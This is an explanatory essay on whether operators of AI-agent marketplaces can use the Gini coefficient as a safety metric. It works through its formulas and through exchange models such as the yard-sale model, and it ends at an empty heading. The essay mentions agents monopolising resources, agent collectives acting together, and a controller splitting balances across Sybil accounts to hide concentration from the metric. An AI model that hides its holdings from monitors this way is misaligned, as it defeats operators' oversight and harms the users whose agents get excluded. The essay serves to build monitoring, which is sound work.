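# The Gini coefficient as a safety metric for economies of trading AI agents

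## What would it mean to watch inequality among trading AI agents?

The Gini coefficient measures how unevenly a population holds something, usually income or wealth. It is 0 when everyone holds the same amount, and close to 1 when one member of a large population holds everything. Economists mostly apply it to countries, but it applies just as well to AI agents (programs, usually built on large language models, that act for someone with little supervision) that hold balances and trade with one another. The marketplace's operator could compute it every minute. It is harder to say whether a rising value would warn of danger, because harmless trading can also make a population unequal.

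Agents already spend money on their own. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes how a developer typically loads a wallet with digital dollars, which the agent spends on data, computing power or help from a stronger model without asking a person to approve each purchase. One payment protocol, x402, had carried more than 138 million such payments on a single blockchain by the third quarter of 2026, and over 87% of them were for less than ten cents. *AI agents are shopping like never before* (Roberts, 2026) describes a Mastercard tool that lets the maker of a granola bar give her agent 400 dollars to build and run an advertising campaign. Agents have also begun to hire and pay each other, and *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (PYMNTS, 2026) covers a cryptocurrency exchange's market where they do this.

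A simulated town is a better example than any of these of an agent economy that someone can watch. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) puts 100 language-model agents into a model of Lakeside, in the Nepali city of Pokhara. Each agent has a cash wallet and a bank balance. The agents work shifts, buy food and pay each other, and some own businesses and set prices and wages. The platform logs every transaction and records the state of the town once per simulated hour. Money enters and leaves only through two recorded outside accounts, one for tourists and one for the government, so the balances have to match the log exactly. The experimenters can also intervene. In one set of runs, they gave 5,000 rupees to each of 20 randomly chosen agents, who still held about 97% of it 311 simulated hours later.

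A market run by a company instead of experimenters would have the same essential parts: agents with balances, a log of trades, and an operator who can freeze an account, charge a fee or stop the market.

Such an operator might first worry about monopoly, in which one agent, or several acting together, corners the money or computing power that all the others need. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes circuit breakers that would automatically slow or halt agent markets, and includes "anomalous resource monopolisation by a single agent collective" among the possible triggers. The operator might also worry about exclusion, since an agent with no money cannot trade, and the person it works for loses access to whatever the market allocates.

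Another harm is exploitation. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) points to early evidence that more capable AI assistants negotiate better deals for their users. It adds that agents may come to negotiate far more often than people ever could, which gives small advantages more chances to add up. The losses would fall on people whose agents get the worse deals. Exploitation is the hardest of the three harms to find in a list of balances, because a ledger records what an agent paid but not what the purchase was worth to its user, so an agent that overpaid for a hotel room leaves the same entry as one that chose an expensive room.

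### The Gini coefficient and the Lorenz curve

Pick two agents at random and note the difference between their balances. The Gini is the average of that difference over all pairs, divided by the mean balance and then halved. For N agents with balances w and mean balance μ:

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|w_i - w_j|}{2N^2\mu}$$

Suppose five agents hold 1, 1, 2, 4 and 12 credits, for a mean of 4. The differences across the ten pairs add up to 50. The double sum counts every pair twice, which makes 100, and pairs each agent with itself, which adds nothing. Dividing 100 by the 25 terms gives an average difference of 4. The Gini is half of this average divided by the mean, or 0.5.

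The Gini also has a geometric meaning. If we rank the agents from poorest to richest and plot the fraction of total wealth held by each poorest fraction of the population, we get the Lorenz curve, which the American economist Max Lorenz invented in 1905, according to CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Measuring the economy*. With perfect equality, the curve is a straight diagonal, because the poorest 40%, for example, hold 40% of the wealth. With inequality, the curve falls below that diagonal. The Gini is twice the area between the two.

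| Rank | Balance | Rank × balance | Share of agents so far | Share of wealth so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 40% | 10% |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 60% | 20% |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 80% | 40% |
| 5 | 12 | 60 | 100% | 100% |

The last two columns give the points of the Lorenz curve. The area under the curve is 0.25 and the area under the diagonal is 0.5. The gap between them is 0.25, which is half the area under the diagonal, so the Gini is again 0.5.

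Comparing every pair gets slow in a big market. For half a million wallets the double sum has about 250 billion terms. Third Bit's *Wealth Inequality in an Exchange Economy*, a programming tutorial, gives the usual shortcut, which sorts the balances from smallest to largest and then needs only one pass through the list:

$$G = \frac{2\sum_{i} i\,w_{(i)} - (N+1)\sum_{i} w_{(i)}}{N\sum_{i} w_{(i)}}$$

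Here w₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest balance. The third column of the table adds up to 85, so the formula gives (170 − 120) / 100, which is again 0.5.

In a small population the Gini cannot reach 1. If one agent holds everything, the formula reduces to 1 − 1/N, which is 0.99 for a hundred agents, 0.8 for five, and 0.67 for three. An alarm set at 0.7 would never go off in a three-agent market, even if one agent held every credit. Some sources put the maximum at 1 because they average only over pairs of different agents, which multiplies the result by N/(N − 1). CORE Econ gives the example of a village of 100 people in which ten landowners hold equal plots and everyone else has none. The first formula gives 0.9 and the distinct-pairs method gives 10/11, or about 0.91. The difference hardly matters in a village of that size, but it matters a good deal to an operator comparing a market of five agents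 with a market of five thousand.

The Gini also loses information by reducing a whole distribution to one number. *Twenty-five years of random asset exchange modeling* (Greenberg and Gao, 2023) notes the standard criticism that populations with very different concentrations of wealth at the top can have the same Gini. Balances of 0, 0, 5, 5 and 10 also give exactly 0.5. The richest agent now holds half the wealth instead of 60%, but two of the five agents have nothing. This market is therefore better than the first for an operator who fears monopoly, but worse for one who fears exclusion.

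### Five requirements for a safety metric

*How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools built for AI agents, calls for monitoring agent payments, including measures of concentration, early indicators of stress, and thresholds at which contained activity becomes a systemic risk. A number that an operator relies on for this monitoring has to meet five requirements.

1. It tracks the harm. The number should move when monopoly, exclusion or exploitation gets worse, and hold fairly still otherwise. The Gini starts with a handicap here because it ignores who holds what: if the richest and poorest agents swap balances, it does not change. In the longest run of the Pokhara town, 26 simulated weeks, the Gini only drifted from 0.674 to 0.643. Meanwhile the correlation between agents' starting and current wealth ranks, which was typically 0.96 after two weeks, had dropped to 0.75. A market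 where the same agents stay poor and a market where agents take turns at being poor can have the same Gini.

2. It has a known baseline, meaning the value, or the path over time, that harmless trading under the same rules would produce. Lei and Lei (2026), in *Incentive Pathologies in a Live LLM Agent Arena*, show what happens without one. They audited a platform, created by the first author, on which 22 agents earn credits for contributing steps of reasoning. The Gini of the agents' scores was 0.577, and they compared it with a threshold of 0.7 that they had chosen by analogy with other studies of concentration. With so few agents the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.41 to 0.72, so the test was inconclusive. A precise measurement would not have helped much, since nobody knew what a healthy arena of this kind should score. National figures are no substitute. Greenberg and Gao list wealth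 Ginis for ten large economies in 2000 that run from 0.55 in China to 0.80 in the United States, and those reflect inheritance, wages and taxes that an agent market may not have.

3. It moves early enough for the operator to act. In that same 26-week run the Gini rose slightly for two weeks, then fell until about week ten and levelled off. Anyone who extrapolated from the first fortnight would have got the direction wrong. This is a single run, but two weeks is about as long as most comparable simulations last. Real agents may leave much less time than that: the median x402 wallet made its first payment 18 minutes after its first deposit in the third quarter of 2026, according to Grigera Naón, compared with 73 days in late 2025.

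4. The operator can measure it reliably. This takes a complete record of balances and a correct list of who the agents are, and the second is harder to get. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, examined nearly 137 million x402 payments and found Ginis above 0.98 among both payers and recipients. (These describe flows of payments and not balances.) Taken at face value, a few giants dominate the market. But 21% of the payments were fictitious, with wallets paying themselves or money going round a closed loop, and another 64% passed between wallets in the same linked cluster. The Gini was accurate for wallets and said little about independent traders. Lei and Lei met a small version of this problem. When they treated certain seats on their platform as a single participant, the Gini rose from 0.577 to 0.625.

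5. It resists manipulation. Ling and colleagues call the number of x402 payments a "Goodhart metric", after the rule that a measure stops being informative once people gain by pushing it. Intermediaries cover the transaction fees, so anyone can inflate the count almost for free; reproducing all 137 million payments would cost about 356,000 dollars in fees. Balances are open to a similar trick. If the agent with 12 credits in the example above splits them across three accounts of 4, the Gini falls from 0.5 to 0.24, although the same controller still has 60% of the money. Accounts that look independent but share a controller are called Sybil identities, and software can open them cheaply.

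A metric could fail one item on the list and still be of some use. For instance, a metric that is easy to game can still detect accidents. Without a baseline, though, the operator cannot interpret any reading.

### Exchange models as a source for the baseline

A simulated economy in which nobody cheats and all agents are equally skilled can help show how harmless trading affects the Gini. Physicists have been simulating such economies since the late 1990s, and the sociologist John Angle published a very similar model in 1986. In these simulations, called exchange models, the computer picks two agents at random, chance decides which of them wins, and the loser pays the winner an amount set by a fixed rule. The computer repeats this for thousands or millions of rounds. Physicists took the idea from gases, where molecules collide in pairs and exchange energy without changing the total.

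The simplest models are useful to a monitor because every cause of inequality in them is known in advance. All the agents are alike, so any gap between them comes from luck and the payment rule. Greenberg and Gao conclude from 25 years of this work that luck and the mechanics of exchange account for a large part of the inequality in real economies, though they concede that the models have yet to explain how actual markets generate their distributions. An operator needs only the weaker and much safer claim that a rise in the Gini is not, on its own, evidence that any agent has misbehaved. The models also generate the same kind of record an operator would have, a log of payments between pairs of accounts.

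The simplest of them rest on four assumptions, and agent markets strain every one.

Models of pairwise exchange often pair agents at random. The x402 payments that Ling and colleagues mapped instead form stars, each centred on one operator. This difference may matter less than it seems, since Greenberg and Gao report that in such models, limits on who can trade with whom tend to have little effect on the final distribution.

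Trade conserves wealth, so one agent's gain is always another's loss. The Pokhara town comes close to this, apart from its two outside accounts. Most real wallets do not, because their owners keep refilling them. Around 90% of the active x402 wallets tracked by Chainalysis, a blockchain analytics firm, received another deposit within 30 days. A steady balance may therefore belong to an agent that trades successfully, or to one that loses money its owner keeps replacing.

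In this literature, risk aversion means the fraction of its wealth that an agent holds back from a trade, whereas economists use the term for the curvature of a utility function. Most models assign each agent a fraction at the start, either the same for everyone or drawn at random, and never change it, but an agent that learns from its losses would change it.

Finally, no agent in these models is more skilled than another. In the plainest ones, a coin toss decides each trade, so agents can't bargain well or badly. Language-model agents are unlikely to be so evenly matched. When Regmi and colleagues replaced the language model running all 100 agents in their town, every outcome they measured changed, while deleting the agents' memories made no detectable difference. They didn't test both models in the same town, but an open marketplace will include many models, so some traders will probably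 be better than others from the start.

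## How unequal does purely random exchange leave a population?

Under the best-known exchange rule, identical agents that trade at random settle at a Gini of 0.5, without any skill or dishonesty. Small changes to the rule can change the Gini to 0.11 in one case below and 0.9 in another, so an operator needs to know the rule to interpret the number.

Several people invented these models independently. In Angle's 1986 model, the loser of each trade hands over a random fraction of its wealth. Eleonora Bennati used fixed payments instead and published in Italian economics journals that physicists overlooked for years. Ispolatov, Krapivsky and Redner studied both kinds of payment in a 1998 paper that Greenberg and Gao treat as the start of the physics literature. Most later work builds on the version in Drăgulescu and Yakovenko's *Statistical mechanics of money* (2000). They were motivated partly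 by the old question of how inequality develops among equal agents that start with equal amounts of money, according to *Applications of statistical mechanics to economics* (2012).

### The basic rule

Every agent starts with the same balance, and each trade moves an amount Δm from the loser to the winner:

$$m_{\text{loser}} \to m_{\text{loser}} - \Delta m, \qquad m_{\text{winner}} \to m_{\text{winner}} + \Delta m$$

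If the loser cannot pay, nothing happens. Drăgulescu and Yakovenko tried three sizes of payment: a single unit, a random fraction of the pair's average balance, and a random fraction of the average balance in the whole population. In each case the balances first spread out symmetrically around the starting value. Then they began to pile up at zero, and in the end they always reached the same exponential distribution, where T is the average balance:

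$$P(m) = \frac{1}{T}\,e^{-m/T}$$

Individual balances keep fluctuating after that, but the overall distribution no longer changes.

A small example shows why the distribution is exponential. Three agents share three credits, which can be divided in ten ways, and pay each other one credit at a time. Any trade that turns one division into another has a reverse trade that is just as likely, so in the long run all ten divisions occur equally often. A given agent has no credits in four of them, one credit in three, two in two, and all three in one. Low balances are more common because they leave more credits for the other agents, who can then divide them in more ways. With many agents and many credits, this declining pattern becomes an exponential curve.

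Drăgulescu and Yakovenko give a shorter argument. If we split the population into two parts, their money adds up and their probabilities multiply, so P(m₁ + m₂) = P(m₁)P(m₂), which only an exponential satisfies. Wagner (2025), in *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution*, points out that the argument does not hold for every rule that conserves money, even though it never mentions the trading rule. It also needs each trade to be as likely as its reverse, as in the three-agent example. Physicists call this condition time-reversal symmetry.

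An exponential distribution of money has a Gini of 0.5, because the average gap between two agents equals the mean balance and the Gini is half that gap divided by the mean. This holds for any mean, so doubling everyone's money leaves the Gini unchanged. Wagner gets the same value from the Lorenz curve, y = x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x), where y is the share of wealth held by the poorest fraction x of agents. By that formula, the poorest half hold 15% of the money and the richest tenth hold 33%.

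Under purely random exchange, the Gini is lower on average in smaller markets. With N agents, it averages 0.5 × (1 − 1/N), which is 0.4 for five agents. With 22 agents, as in Lei and Lei's arena, it would average 0.48 with a standard deviation of 0.06.

An operator who gives every agent the same starting balance should therefore expect the Gini to climb from 0 towards 0.5 even when nothing is wrong. The speed of the climb depends on the size of the payments. Drăgulescu and Yakovenko had to compress the time axis for the single-unit rule by a factor of 500 to show it on the same graph as one of the larger-payment rules.

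Two simulations with more realistic rules still ended at the exponential distribution. In one, agents took turns being a firm that borrowed capital, hired workers and sold a product to several customers. In the other, who paid whom was fixed in advance, much as an employer pays a worker and the worker pays a grocer.

Credit does change the Gini. When Drăgulescu and Yakovenko let agents with an average balance of 1,000 run up debts of as much as 800, the distribution kept its shape but stretched, and the average gap between two agents rose from 1,000 to 1,800. The mean was still 1,000, so the Gini went from 0.5 to 0.9. (Once balances can be negative, the Gini can even exceed 1.)

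### Agents that hold something back

Agents rarely gamble everything they own on one trade. Chakraborti and Chakrabarti, in a second paper called *Statistical mechanics of money*, also from 2000, had each agent keep a fraction λ of its balance out of every trade. The two partners put the rest into a pot, and a random number ε between 0 and 1 decides how they split it:

$$m_i' = \lambda m_i + \epsilon(1-\lambda)(m_i+m_j)$$
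$$m_j' = \lambda m_j + (1-\epsilon)(1-\lambda)(m_i+m_j)$$

Each agent's stake is therefore 1 − λ. If λ is zero, the exponential comes back. As λ rises, the most common balance moves up from zero towards the average, and the distribution comes very close to a Gamma distribution, a family of humped curves that includes the exponential as a special case. Its shape parameter is

$$n = 1 + \frac{3\lambda}{1-\lambda}$$

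and a larger n means a narrower hump. Joseph and Chakrabarti (2021), in *Variation of Gini and Kolkata Indices with Saving Propensity*, use a standard formula for the Gini of such a curve:

$$G = \frac{\Gamma(n+\tfrac{1}{2})}{\sqrt{\pi}\;\Gamma(n+1)}$$

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. When n is a whole number, the formula gives the chance that 2n coin tosses produce equal numbers of heads and tails.

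| Fraction held back (λ) | Stake | Gamma shape (n) | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 75% | 2 | 0.375 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 4 | 0.27 |
| 0.75 | 25% | 10 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 28 | 0.11 |

Joseph and Chakrabarti checked the first two rows by simulating 500 agents, and got 0.49 and 0.37. The Gamma curve is only an approximation. Lallouache, Jedidi and Chakraborti (2010), in *Wealth distribution*, proved that it matches the true distribution's mean, variance and skewness but gets the fourth moment slightly wrong. The error is far too small to matter to an operator.

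If every agent in a market becomes more cautious, the Gini falls, but this isn't necessarily good news. Chakraborti and Chakrabarti found that when agents hold back a larger fraction λ of their money from each trade, the population takes longer to settle, and at λ = 1 trade stops. A falling Gini could therefore mean only that the agents have become reluctant to trade.

The Gini also depends on whether agents' caution is steady or varies over time, not just on its average level. In *Kinetic Exchange Income Distribution Models with Saving Propensities*, Paul, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) simulated 1,000 agents that switched at random between holding back nothing and holding back practically everything. The Gini rose slowly as agents spent more time holding back. Paul and colleagues suggest that this is because an agent in its saving phase collects from partners who are staking everything,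 while risking nothing itself. When caution is steady, more of it lowers the Gini.

Permanent differences in agents' saving rates have a much bigger effect. In *Money in Gas-Like Markets*, Chatterjee, Chakrabarti and Manna gave each agent its own fixed saving rate, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. This produced a heavy upper tail, in which the number of agents above a given balance fell roughly in inverse proportion to that balance, far more slowly than in an exponential distribution.

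Each agent puts a fraction 1 − λ of its balance into the pot and takes out half the pot on average, however little it put in. A cautious agent's balance therefore keeps growing until the small fraction it stakes is as much money as other agents put in. In the long run, an agent's average balance is proportional to 1/(1 − λ), so an agent that stakes 1% ends up with fifty times as much as one that stakes 50%. Greenberg and Gao call this feature arguably unrealistic, and add that the thriftiest agents get richest even if the rule favours the poorer partner.

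These studies report the tail rather than the Gini, but the proportionality gives a minimum for the Gini. For 1,000 agents with stakes evenly spaced from 0.1% to 100%, the Gini of long-run average balances is 0.73, and luck makes the Gini of actual balances higher. This population would exceed Lei and Lei's threshold of 0.7 even if every pot were split at random and no agent broke a rule.

### More than two traders at once

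Auctions and joint projects involve several parties. *Exploring the impact of multi-agent wealth exchange model on inequality reduction* (Banerjee, 2025) simulates groups of up to six agents that pool all their money and share it out again. The paper averages its results over 10,000 runs, each with 100 agents and a million trades.

| Agents in each trade | Gini |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.497 |
| 3 | 0.418 |
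| 4 | 0.391 |
| 5 | 0.377 |
| 6 | 0.368 |

The Gini values approach 1/3, the Gini of a population whose balances are spread evenly between zero and twice the average. With six agents, the Gini is still noticeably higher.

Banerjee attributes the fall in the Gini to the number of agents in each trade and the way they share the pot. The sharing rule seems to be responsible. Under these rules, no agent can take more than 2/n of a pot shared by n agents, which is two thirds of the pot with three agents and one third with six. If the cap is removed so that every division of the pot is equally likely, the distribution becomes exponential again, with a Gini of 0.5, however many agents take part. Banerjee cites proofs of this for reversible rules, and the firms that Drăgulescu and Yakovenko simulated are another example. An operator who sees group trades in the log would need to know how the groups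 divide their money before expecting a lower Gini.

### Even odds are not the same as fair trade

In most of these models, the Gini settles well below 1 because money flows, on average, from richer partners to poorer ones.

Suppose an agent with 12 credits and one with 4 pool all their money and split it at random. Each leaves with 8 credits on average, so the richer agent has an expected loss of 4, even though both are equally likely to get the bigger share. If both hold back half their money, the expected loss falls to 2 credits. In general, it is (1 − λ)/2 times the gap between them, where λ is the fraction each holds back, so a larger gap means a larger expected transfer to the poorer agent.

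The flow is harder to see when every payment is a single credit. Two agents that both have money are in effect tossing a fair coin for equal sums, so neither gains on average. But an agent with nothing can win a credit and cannot lose one. In Drăgulescu and Yakovenko's equations, an agent with money loses credits at a rate of 1 but gains them at a rate of only 1 − P₀, where P₀ is the fraction of agents that are broke, because a broke partner can't pay. This slight downward pull on every agent with money is enough to keep the distribution stable. In one of their 1998 models, Ispolatov, Krapivsky and Redner removed broke agents from the market instead of letting them win credits back, and one agent eventually ended up with everything.

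A trade has even odds if each side is equally likely to win. It is fair if neither side's expected wealth changes, which also depends on how much each side can win or lose. In Ispolatov's other model, the loser pays a fixed fraction of its own balance. If that fraction is a tenth, the agent with 12 credits stands to lose 1.2 credits or win 0.4. Both outcomes are equally likely, so the richer agent's expected loss is 0.4 credits. Greenberg and Gao observe that if agents could refuse to trade, trading in this economy would stop as soon as any of them got ahead.

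The reassuring Gini coefficient of 0.5 depends on exchange rules that favour the poor. The yard-sale model removes this advantage by having both partners stake the same sum, a fraction of the poorer one's wealth. Even odds then favour neither side, and wealth concentrates without limit.

So no single Gini is normal for a market of trading agents. We should expect 0.5 where agents pool everything they have, but 0.5 is nearly double the baseline, and worth investigating, where they all hold back half. It would be oddly low where agents can borrow heavily or where some are permanently more cautious than others. The operator has to work out the baseline from the market's rules, including its credit limits and what happens to an account that reaches zero.

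### Does it matter that real agents have reasons to trade?

An economist would object that agents buy things because they want them, not at random, so we might learn nothing about a real market from a model that leaves out preferences.

Chakrabarti and Chakrabarti (2009), in *Microeconomics of the ideal gas like market models*, answer this by deriving the saving rule from agents that pursue their own interests. Two agents meet, each with some money and a supply of a good that only it produces. Both value the goods and the money according to a Cobb-Douglas utility function, a textbook form that raises each quantity to a power and multiplies the results:

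$$U = x_1^{\alpha_1}\, x_2^{\alpha_2}\, m^{\alpha_m}, \qquad \alpha_1+\alpha_2+\alpha_m = 1$$

Agents with these preferences divide their budgets in fixed proportions: a share α₁ goes on the first good, α₂ on the second, and they keep α_m as money. Prices adjust until the two agents have bought everything on offer. The first agent then has a balance of

$$m_1' = \alpha_m m_1 + \alpha_1(m_1+m_2)$$

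With λ = α_m and ε = α₁/(α₁ + α₂), this is exactly Chakraborti and Chakrabarti's rule. As the value agents put on keeping money falls to zero, so does λ, and the agents again split the whole pot.

The derivation also explains why a richer agent would accept a trade that costs it money on average. The agent gets goods in return, and both sides end up better off. The ledger would still show a net flow of money from the richer agent to the poorer one.

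This requires strong assumptions. The randomness now comes from the agents' tastes instead of the trade, so α₁ must vary at random from one meeting to the next while α_m stays the same, a condition Chakrabarti and Chakrabarti themselves call "rather restrictive". The two partners must also have identical tastes each time they meet. The goods perish, so agents can build up wealth only as money. Each agent also accepts the market price as given, although it is the only seller of its good. An annex to the paper prints parts of a review by an anonymous economist, who admired the synthesis but said that its "implausibilities as economics will be apparent to economists".

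Motives can also combine with chance more loosely. In *Thermal Macroeconomics* (2024), agents meet at random and favour outcomes that raise their utility, but they make errors, which can be as rare as the modeller likes as long as they remain possible. Drăgulescu and Yakovenko expected trade among many agents with different strategies to be complex enough to be effectively random, as energy exchange between colliding atoms is, even though atoms follow deterministic laws. They had not tested this, and conceded that their results fit best "a closed community of gamblers". Wagner doubts that real wealth formation has the reversibility that the exponential distribution needs. His analysis of millions of Ethereum transactions points to a highly unequal steady state.

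In the utility-based derivation, being a better producer doesn't make an agent richer, which may be the derivation's most serious gap for a market of AI agents. If one agent doubles its output, the price of its good halves and its revenue stays the same.

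## Why do fair trades push the Gini coefficient towards one?

In the yard-sale model, the best-known model of fair trade, the Gini coefficient keeps rising until one agent has practically all the wealth. This happens even though the agents are identical, a coin toss decides every trade, and neither side gains on average.

Anirban Chakraborti, who had helped to devise the saving rule two years earlier, introduced the model in 2002, and the science writer Brian Hayes named it later that year. Two agents meet at random, and the amount at stake is a fraction f of what the poorer one has:

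$$\Delta w = f\,\min(w_i, w_j)$$

If f is a tenth, an agent with 12 credits and one with 4 each stand to win or lose 0.4 credits when they trade. Boghosian, Johnson and Marcq (2014) point out in *An H theorem for Boltzmann's equation for the Yard-Sale Model* that neither agent has a strategic reason to avoid the other, because neither expects to gain or lose on average.

Börgers and Greengard (2023), in *A new probabilistic analysis of the yard-sale model*, describe the transfer as a pricing error made because one side lacked information, so the agents don't have to be gambling. An agent that pays 10.20 credits for data worth 10 transfers 0.20 to the seller. On this reading, wealth includes the value of what an agent has bought. An operator who sees only the 10.20 credits leaving the account would have to value the data to find the 0.20.

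### Why most agents lose at a fair game

Suppose an agent with 100 credits stakes 10% each time and always meets richer partners. After two trades it is equally likely to have 121, 99, 99 or 81 credits. The average is still 100, but three of the four outcomes leave the agent worse off. One win and one loss, in either order, multiply its wealth by

$$(1+f)(1-f) = 1 - f^2$$

which is 0.99 when f is 0.1. The missing credit goes to the richer partners.

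These small losses add up. After 100 trades, an agent with as many wins as losses has 61 credits, and only about 31% of all agents are ahead of where they started. After 1,000 trades, such an agent has less than one credit, and about 5% of all agents are ahead. The average stays at 100 credits because the gains of a few very lucky agents offset the losses of the others.

Wealth can concentrate even when each trade gives the poorer agent a slight advantage. *Is Inequality Inevitable?*, Boghosian's article in Scientific American, illustrates this with a casino that adds 20% to the money on the table if a coin lands heads and takes 17% if it lands tails. The gambler's expected gain on 100 dollars is 1.50 dollars per flip, but if the money stays on the table, five heads and five tails turn 100 dollars into 98.02. If 1,000 agents trade on these terms, with the poorer partner in the gambler's position,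 one agent still ends up with nearly everything.

Wagner compares a market of two agents to a random walk between owning nothing and owning everything. Under the yard-sale rule, the steps get shorter as the walker nears either end. An agent that is almost broke can win only tiny amounts, so it needs a long run of luck to recover.

### Why the expected Gini cannot fall

Suppose that 100 agents have one credit each, and two of them trade at f = 0.1. One ends up with 1.1 credits and the other with 0.9. Each differs by 0.1 from each of the other 98 agents, and the two differ from each other by 0.2, so the differences sum to 19.8. Counting every pair twice gives 39.6, and dividing by 2N²μ, or 20,000, gives a Gini of about 0.002. The Gini is the same whichever agent wins. If all 100 agents trade once, half have 1.1 credits and half have 0.9, and the Gini is 0.05.

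Some fair trades don't raise the Gini on average. If the first two agents meet again before anyone else has traded, the poorer one stakes 0.09 credits. If it wins, the balances become 0.99 and 1.01 and the Gini drops to 0.0002. If it loses, they become 0.81 and 1.19 and the Gini rises to 0.0038. The average of these two results is 0.002, the same as before the trade.

The Gini can therefore fall during a single run, but its expected value never falls. The proof takes two steps. First, if total wealth is fixed, the Gini is a convex function of the balances. This means that if we average two possible sets of balances agent by agent, the Gini of the result is at most the average of the two Ginis. This is true because the Gini adds up the absolute differences between balances, and the absolute value of an average is never more than the average of the absolute values.

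Second, under fair trade each balance is a martingale, meaning that its expected value after the next trade equals its value now. If w is the list of balances before a trade and w′ the list after it, then

$$E[G(w')] \;\ge\; G(E[w']) \;=\; G(w)$$

The argument works for any stake and any way of pairing agents, as long as the trades are fair and no money enters or leaves the economy.

For a single trade we can say exactly how much the expected Gini rises. If agents i and j each stand to win or lose s credits on a coin toss, the rise is

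$$\frac{1}{N^2\mu}\left[\sum_{k \ne i,j}\big(s-|w_i-w_k|\big)_+ + \sum_{k \ne i,j}\big(s-|w_j-w_k|\big)_+ + \big(2s-|w_i-w_j|\big)_+\right]$$

where the plus sign means that a negative bracket counts as zero. A bracket is positive only if the trade could carry one of the traders past another agent's balance. When everyone starts level, every trade can do this, so the Gini climbs quickly. Once balances are far apart, many trades leave the expected Gini unchanged, and the actual reading is as likely to fall as to rise. In a large market these ups and downs mostly cancel out, but in a small one the operator will see them.

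### The theorem for very large populations

Boghosian and colleagues proved that the Gini never falls in a population large enough for a smooth density P(w) to describe the number of agents at each level of wealth. In such a population, the luck of individual trades averages out, so it doesn't cause temporary dips in the Gini. Boghosian had already conjectured from simulations that one agent would end up with everything.

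The derivation starts from a Boltzmann equation, adapted from the theory of gases, which gives the rate at which agents reach and leave each level of wealth. The equation treats the balances of two trading partners as independent. In this version, the stake is a random fraction β between −1 and 1, and its sign, which is equally likely to be positive or negative, determines who wins.

The next step is to find out how the Gini responds when the density changes. Its functional derivative is the amount by which the Gini changes, per agent, if we add a few agents at wealth w. With the population and the mean balance both scaled to 1, it is

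$$\frac{\delta G}{\delta P(w)} = 2\left[-w + \int_0^w P(x)\,(w-x)\,dx\right]$$

The slope of this curve is −2 times the share of agents richer than w. It therefore falls steeply among the poor and flattens out among the rich, which makes it convex. An agent that moves up or down by the same amount with equal probability will, on average, land at a higher point on the curve than where it started. To get the change in the Gini over time, Boghosian and colleagues multiply the curve by the rate at which the density is changing and add up over all levels of wealth:

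$$\frac{dG}{dt} = \int_0^\infty \frac{\delta G}{\delta P(w)}\,\frac{\partial P(w)}{\partial t}\,dw$$

Their proof splits the Boltzmann equation into two parts. The first describes trades as if every agent staked a fraction of its own wealth. The second corrects this for trades with a poorer partner, where the partner's wealth determines the stake. They argue that neither part can lower the Gini coefficient.

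That is true of the first part, which consists of fair bets on a convex curve. The 2014 argument for the correction assumes that β is positive, but β is negative half the time. Taking both signs into account, the correction slows the rise because it makes the richer partner's bet smaller. When we add the parts back together, every agent is still making a fair bet, though sometimes a smaller one, so the theorem holds and the Gini still cannot fall.

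A second proof avoids this difficulty. If trades are small and frequent, the Boltzmann equation simplifies to a Fokker-Planck equation, which describes how random jitter spreads out a density. Cohen and Boghosian (2023), in *Bounding the approach to oligarchy in a variant of the yard-sale model*, write the result as

$$\frac{dG}{dt} = 2\int_0^\infty D(w)\,P(w)^2\,dw, \qquad D(w) = \frac{\gamma}{2}\int_0^\infty \min(w,x)^2\,P(x)\,dx$$

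D(w) measures how much an agent's wealth fluctuates. Neither D nor P² can be negative, so the Gini cannot fall. Like the brackets in the formula for a single trade, P² makes inequality grow fastest where many agents have similar balances and can easily overtake each other. γ is proportional to the square of the stake, so halving the stake makes the whole process take four times as many trades.

The Gini tends to 1. In the limit, the density is zero at every positive level of wealth, but the mean balance hasn't changed. For example, if one agent out of N holds everything, the share of agents with any money is 1/N, which vanishes as N grows, while the total stays the same. Wagner simulated half a million agents staking a quarter of the poorer partner's wealth, and the Gini approached 1. Along the way, the balances spread out evenly over orders of magnitude, with about as many agents between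 1 and 10 credits as between 10 and 100.

Physicists compare the theorem to the second law of thermodynamics, with the Gini in place of entropy. *A gradient flow perspective on McKean-Vlasov equations in econophysics* (Cohen, 2024) proves it in a few lines for a class of fair exchange rules in which total wealth is fixed and no agent ever reaches zero. Cohen also argues that these markets always change in the way that raises the Gini fastest, where "fastest" depends on the trading rule because the rule defines the distance between two wealth distributions. This second argument is a formal calculation that Cohen doesn't present as rigorous.

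### Who ends up with everything?

Real markets have a finite number of agents, and *A Simple Probabilistic Approach of the Yard-Sale Model* (Chorro, 2015) gives a short proof for this case. Each agent's balance is a martingale, because fair trades don't change it on average, and it can't go below zero or above the total wealth in the market. By a standard theorem, a martingale that stays within fixed limits must converge. But balances can't converge while two agents with money keep trading, so in the limit one agent has all the money.

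An agent ends up with either everything or nothing, and its expected balance never changes, so its probability of getting everything equals its initial share of the wealth. If 100 agents start with equal wealth, each has a 1% chance. Börgers and Greengard note that this remains true if some agents are permanently more cautious than others.

No agent goes broke, because it stakes only a fraction of what it has in each trade. Chorro shows that with two agents and small stakes, the expected time until one of them has everything is infinite. But the loser's share shrinks quickly, and by Chorro's formula it falls tenfold about every 460 trades at a stake of 10%.

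Börgers and Greengard prove without martingales that wealth condenses. They set total wealth to 1 and track the sum of the squared balances, a measure of concentration that antitrust regulators also use. A fair trade with an amount ω at stake raises this sum by 2ω² on average. The sum cannot exceed 1, so the expected total of ω² over all future trades is at most one half.

Large trades must therefore eventually stop. On average, at most 5,000 trades can ever put 1% or more of the market's wealth at stake. Since every pair keeps meeting, the stakes can shrink to nothing only if at least one partner in every pair is nearly broke, so only one agent can be rich. The proof also works if the odds favour the richer partner.

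### Markets with equal expected returns

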